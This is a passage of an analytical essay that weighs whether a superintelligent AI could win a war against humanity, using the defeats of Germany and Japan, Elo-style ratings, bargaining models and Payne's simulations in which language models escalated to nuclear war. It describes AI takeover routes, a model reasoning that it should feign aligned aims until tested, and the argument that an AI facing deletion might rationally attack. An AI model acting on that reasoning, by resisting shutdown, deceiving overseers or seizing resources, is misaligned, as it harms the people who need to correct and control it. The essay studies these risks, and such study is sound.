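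Weisiger reasons that enemies respond. Armies try to be unpredictable, and game theorists call choosing at random among several moves a mixed strategy. At rock, paper, scissors, even a perfect player can't expect to win more than a third of the rounds against someone who chooses at random. Armies also hide, spread out and defend in depth, so even the best route through them leads to heavy losses. In Ukraine, both sides answered drones with jammers and nets. Modern firepower destroys equipment so quickly that an army directed by an AI would depend on how fast its factories could replace the losses. Weisiger also expects an early military AI to have blind spots that an enemy could exploit, because the AI systems of 2025 solved hard problems but failed at simple ones.

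His argument is even stronger for an attacker who needs several consecutive victories, as Germany did. A commander with a 60 per cent chance of winning each campaign wins four in a row only 13 per cent of the time. With a 90 per cent chance in each, he still fails to win all four about one time in three.

But part of the risk in any gamble comes from ignorance, which an AI might reduce. At Midway, Nimitz took a smaller risk than he seemed to, because his codebreakers had read the Japanese orders. In 1940, Manstein did not know that the best French reserves would go to Breda. An AI with access to French orders would have known, though it still could not have foreseen the rumour that made French troops flee the Bulson ridge. Weisiger himself thinks an AI would most plausibly outdo people in cyber operations, but he adds that it would have no reliable way into computers kept off all networks.

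*AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, 2026) reports that all sides used AI to find and track targets in the 2026 war between the United States and Iran. American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks, but the war then became a months-long hunt for hidden missiles and drones. This is early evidence that supports Weisiger's point that enemies adapt to faster targeting. It is little evidence about a much more capable AI, because the systems used were far from superintelligent and worked under human command.

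### Whether a better strategist would have attacked

German planners failed to ask some questions about Soviet reserves and British food, though asking them did not require genius. A strategist who asked them might have avoided some of the campaigns or fought them differently, but even observers in London and Washington misjudged the Red Army.

But better judgement would not have changed anyone's aims. Hitler wanted land in the east, and an accurate count of Soviet divisions would have given him a reason to wait or look for another method, but not necessarily to give up the idea. An AI whose aims conflicted with those of humans might likewise cooperate until it expected to win. The German and Japanese defeats would then be a poor guide to its chances, because Germany and Japan attacked without waiting for good odds.

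An experiment from January 2024 shows that an AI can at least reason this way. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the model Claude, trained a version of it with a hidden aim. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) reports that during testing the model reasoned that it should pretend to share its makers' aims until it had passed. The researchers had set out to create such a model, so the result does not show how often one would arise by accident.

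Lindsay doubts that a machine could supply strategic judgement. He argues that AI can help with observing and acting, but that deciding what a war is for depends on goals and values that only people have. In November 2025 he put the chance that AI would surpass humans in every area by 2041 at close to zero. Salib and Goldstein report that two months later Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gave even odds of artificial general intelligence by 2030. Even if Lindsay is wrong about what AI can do, he is right to worry that leaders will expect too much of it and stumble into long wars that it fails to win. German leaders made a similar mistake in 1941, when they trusted a method that had worked in France.

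### One decision-maker or many

A single AI could avoid some of the internal rivalry that hurt Germany and Japan. Japan's navy hid its losses at Midway from the army, and Hitler's staffs competed for the same troops. Salib and Goldstein suggest that millions of copies of one AI would in effect be a single decision-maker if they had identical goals and could coordinate. Such copies would have no separate careers or budgets to protect.

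Copies of a superintelligence might also share the same blind spots. The British could stop Marshall's plan to land in France in 1942 because they had different experience and were free to refuse. Suppose each of three advisers has a one in five chance of missing a fatal flaw in a plan. If they judge independently, all three miss it less than 1 per cent of the time. If they are identical copies looking at the same evidence in the same way, they all miss it 20 per cent of the time, so their agreement is no more reliable than one adviser's opinion.

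An AI could assign some of its copies to try to defeat the plan, as armies do in war games. This helps only if the copies approach the problem differently and the decision-maker accepts unwelcome results, which Yamamoto's staff failed to do before Midway.

AIs might also not be united. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein imagines different AI systems having to pool money, vote and punish rule-breakers before they could act together. They might then develop factions.

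A unified AI could also have something like an ideology, in the form of a fixed aim or false belief that it learned in training and that none of its copies questioned. Even without racial contempt, the copies could repeat Germany's mistake of 1941, when nobody with power tested the belief that the Soviet state would collapse.

### Payne's simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested how AI models behave in a crisis by having GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. The models' makers have since released stronger ones. In each turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the enemy's next move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. The choices ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, which Payne scored at 1,000.

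Payne built friction into the game by having the program occasionally replace a model's chosen action with a more violent one. Only the side that had made the move knew this was an accident. Accidents occurred in 86 per cent of matches, but this figure reflects the rules of the game and is not evidence that the models were careless. An average game lasted about sixteen turns with two moves in each, so a 6 per cent chance of an accident per move would be enough to produce that figure. Small risks add up in the same way in any long operation, however clever the commander is. In two games, GPT-5.2 chose to stop short of all-out nuclear war, but an accident started one anyway.

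The models also struggled with the culminating point. They pressed on more often than they stopped to secure their gains, although Claude sometimes saw when to stop. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing. Payne suggests they may have thought any concession would ruin their reputation. Japan's leaders similarly feared in 1941 that each concession would bring further American demands.

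Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's results against other models. It lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one, and the median of its highest escalation scores rose from 175 to 900. Near the end of a twelve-turn game, Claude had a commanding lead in territory and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as weakness. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. In another game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding a real attack, but still forecast that GPT-5.2 would hold back. French intelligence made a similar mistake in 1940, when it had warnings of an attack at Sedan but expected the main blow elsewhere.

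In every game about a rising and a declining power, the models argued for acting before an opportunity closed. The instructions for at least one scenario included a warning that the opportunity might not come again, so the models may partly have been repeating it. They had also learned from human writing, including Cold War strategy, and may have picked up human habits from it.

AI Frontiers objects that such studies do not describe how governments would decide on nuclear war. It expects no leader to give up that decision, and notes that Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in late 2024 to keep it under human control. The objection is fair, but Payne's study is still useful as a test of strategic judgement. The models showed extensive knowledge of deception and credibility but misread their opponents at critical moments. A superintelligence might do much better, but these games give no reason to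 assume that fluent reasoning guarantees good judgement.

### Replies from technological lead

Even with perfect judgement, Japan in 1941 could not have matched the output of American shipyards. Several writers argue that such a material disadvantage would not stop an AI with sufficiently advanced technology.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) compare the sole owner of a superintelligence to the Spanish conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with only a few hundred men and brought down an empire of millions. But he relied on many local allies who resented Aztec rule, and smallpox killed many of the defenders. The case suggests that a small force can win by recruiting its enemy's subjects as well as by having better weapons. Germany squandered a similar opportunity in 1941, when some people in the Soviet Union welcomed its troops.

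In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner compares a lead in superintelligence to the American-led coalition's technological lead in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and the coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and guns but destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in sensors, guided weapons and aircraft. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, because the AI would compress decades of military research into a few years.

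The coalition was also far richer than Iraq, controlled the air, bombed for weeks before the ground attack, and sought only to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. After 2003 the United States had similar superiority but failed when it tried to impose a new form of government on Iraq, for reasons that Weisiger points out were other than a lack of military power. The Gulf War is good evidence that a large technological lead can cancel out numbers in battle, but weaker evidence that it can achieve whatever the winner wants afterwards.

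The defeats of Germany and Japan show what happens to an army that fights somewhat better than a much larger enemy with similar weapons. They do not show what a technological lead of decades would do, because neither country ever had a general lead of 20 years, and Japan was behind in radar.

### Kokotajlo's ratings

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, tries to put such leads on a scale. He borrows the Elo system, which rates chess players so that the gap between two ratings gives each player's chance of winning. He guesses that the Axis in 1941 stood about 300 points below the rest of the world combined. In the standard formula, a side that is D points behind wins with probability

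1 ÷ (1 + 10^(D/400))

For 300 points this is 1 ÷ (1 + 5.62), or about 15 per cent.

| Points behind | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 100 | 36% |
| 200 | 24% |
| 300 | 15% |
| 400 | 9% |
| 800 | 1% |

Kokotajlo based his guess of 300 points on the outcome, reasoning that the Allies won but were not certain to. The 15 per cent therefore expresses his opinion without adding evidence for it. A historian who gave the Axis only the slightest chance might say 800 points. The figure still matters for the argument from history, because if a superintelligence had the same odds as the Axis on this estimate, humanity would lose about one time in seven.

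Kokotajlo also guesses that the Germany of 1939, sent back to 1910, would have been about 400 points above the whole world. Together his guesses imply that the world gained at least 700 points between 1910 and 1941, or about 23 a year. At that rate, a technological lead of about 13 years could have closed the Axis's 300-point deficit. A lead of about 30 years would have put it 400 points ahead, with a 91 per cent chance of winning.

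One objection to the comparison with 1910 is supply. German tanks and aircraft needed petrol, spare parts and special steels, and the industry of 1910 could hardly have provided enough. The invaders might have won every battle until their fuel ran out. Better designs add military power only as fast as someone can build and supply the weapons, so a lead in years of research overstates the lead on the battlefield.

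Kokotajlo's main claim is about speed. He uses a forecast by the researcher Paul Christiano that AI will bring something like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. If so, a lead equivalent to 30 years would take three years at 10 times the speed and less than four months at 100 times.

To stay ahead, the leader doesn't have to invent more than everyone else combined, as long as it keeps its discoveries secret. Suppose one project makes 10 discoveries a year, and nine others make 10 each and publish them all. After three years the nine can use 270 discoveries, while the secretive project can use those and 30 of its own. If discoveries also speed up further research, the gap widens faster.

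Secrets leak, however. Kokotajlo notes that Britain failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, though he thinks a single AI project could guard its secrets better than a whole economy. Soviet spies penetrated the American atomic bomb project, but the Soviet Union still took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb. The United States did not use its monopoly during those years to disarm the Soviet Union, so a large lead need not end in conquest. In 2019 Kokotajlo estimated at least a 30 per cent chance that one project would gain a decisive advantage even without a sudden jump in AI ability.

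### Nuclear weapons

Neither world war can show how a superintelligence would fare against a country able to retaliate with nuclear weapons. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage only if it both increased the owner's military power too quickly for rivals to catch up or interfere and overcame their nuclear deterrent.

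Aschenbrenner thinks a superintelligence could neutralize an enemy's nuclear weapons. Better sensors might find submarines, tiny drones might sabotage missiles, and robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. Weisiger finds it almost impossible to imagine a rational leader attempting this, because a single surviving weapon could do intolerable harm. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* expects that even an early superintelligence would find it very hard, partly because governments can keep their launch systems off every network. The paper also says a transition lasting months or years would probably give China time to notice and respond to an American lead.

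An attacker who must find every submarine and missile can't let anything go wrong, so Weisiger and IAPS have the stronger argument about an early superintelligence. Their argument weakens if a large lead lasts long enough for the leader to build the weapons Aschenbrenner describes. Nuclear deterrence also works differently against an AI acting alone, which may have no cities to threaten.

### Whether an AI would start weak

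An AI acting for itself would at first own no territory or factories. Salib and Goldstein sort AIs by how well humans could resist them. In June 2026 they still counted existing systems as low-power, meaning that people could reliably control them. They write that a more capable AI might gain strength by persuading people to help, making promises in return for resources, or copying itself to other computers. If the law let it own property and make contracts, it could also earn money openly.

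AI persuasion has some precedent. In 2022 Meta's program CICERO outplayed the average human at Diplomacy, a board game about the European powers before the First World War. It did well partly by making alliances and then breaking them. Diplomacy is much simpler than real politics, though, and its players expect betrayal.

The time an AI would need to build its own economy depends on where it starts. Aschenbrenner thinks robot labour could plausibly raise growth to tens of per cent a year, though he admits that unknown frictions might slow it. For comparison, American output grew by about 12 per cent a year between 1940 and 1945. The table shows how many years an AI, or a country that owns one, would need to match the combined output of the rest of the world if that output grew by 3 per cent a year.

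| Share of world output at the start | Growing 30% a year | Growing 50% a year | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 years | 12 years | 7 years |
| 10% | 9 years | 6 years | 3 years |
| 25% | 5 years | 3 years | under 2 years |

A large country with this kind of growth could soon outproduce the coalition against it, which Germany never managed. An AI that started with 1 per cent would need much longer, and its rivals would have years to notice and cut off its supplies.

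But an AI may not need an economy of its own. No German or Japanese officer ran Allied railways or arms factories, whereas governments and companies are already using AI inside their own organisations. AI Frontiers reported in June 2026 that most military uses of AI were in support roles such as logistics and medicine. The more of this work people hand over, the less an AI resembles an outside power like Germany that has to conquer what it needs. How weak it would be at the start depends largely on what access people give it and whether they can take that access back.

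### Attacking at poor odds

The material argument gives some reason to expect that an AI would lose an early conflict, but that is no guarantee that it would not start one. Goldstein uses the theory that explains wars by failed bargains, including the preventive wars of declining states. Let p be the attacker's chance of winning, d the share of resources that war destroys, and q the share the attacker expects to keep in peace. It prefers war if

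p(1 − d) > q

If war destroys a fifth of the resources, a 50 per cent chance of winning is worth 40 per cent of the original total. A 15 per cent chance, the figure from Kokotajlo's rating of the Axis, is worth 12 per cent, so an AI that expected to keep a quarter of the resources in peace would prefer not to fight. If it expected its owners to delete it or change its goals, q, the share it expects to keep in peace, would be close to zero, and even a 15 per cent chance could be worth taking.

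Salib and Goldstein reach a similar conclusion with a simple game in which humans and an AI each choose whether to attack the other. The payoffs are only illustrative.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **The AI leaves humans alone** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with 1,000 instead of 3,000. Salib and Goldstein think current law creates this situation by letting companies delete or retrain their AIs at any time. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) also finds that an AI could have more reason to confront humans if it expects to be attacked or shut down soon. The danger comes mainly from AIs whose goals differ from their owners', since an AI that shared its owners'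 goals would accept being switched off.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to own property, make contracts and sue, so that AIs and humans would both gain more from years of trade than from war. The events of 1941 offer mixed support. Japan decided to attack the United States after losing access to American oil, as the theory would predict. But Germany invaded the Soviet Union while still receiving Soviet goods, because Hitler wanted to own the source of the supplies. Salib and Goldstein concede that trade would also fail to restrain an AI so powerful that it had nothing to gain from humans and no reason to fear a war.

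War is also more likely if the two sides disagree about who would win. If war destroys a fifth of the resources, no peaceful bargain can satisfy both sides if their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 125 per cent. For example, if an AI gives itself a 60 per cent chance and humans give themselves 90 per cent, the AI wants at least 48 per cent of the total and the humans want at least 72. Goldstein expects such disagreements because tests measure AI abilities poorly, the two sides have never fought before, and many people find it hard to imagine an AI as anything but an obedient tool. Humans could then be the ones to misjudge their opponent, as the Germans did in 1941.

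Governments may also act because they fear a rival's AI. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to sabotage a state's bid for sole control of superintelligence, and think the threat could deter such a bid. Katzke and Futerman warn that a rival might attack data centres or chip factories before the bid succeeded. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adds that rivals might take extreme measures even if the shift in power they feared was technically impossible. German generals in 1914 likewise acted on a forecast of Russian strength that nobody could verify. Weisiger thinks such wars are unlikely if leaders understand how limited the advantage of being first would be, so the danger depends partly on whether leaders believe him or Aschenbrenner.

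### The harm a losing side can do

An AI that could not win might still do terrible damage before people stopped it. Salib and Goldstein write that an AI of roughly human ability might use cyberattacks, biological weapons and drones, among other means, and note that a side facing defeat can destroy whatever the winner hoped to gain. In Payne's games, the models that reached all-out nuclear war did so when they were close to losing at a deadline.

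Germany had probably lost its chance of victory by December 1941, when its army failed to take Moscow. It fought on for more than three years and murdered most of its six million Jewish victims in that time.
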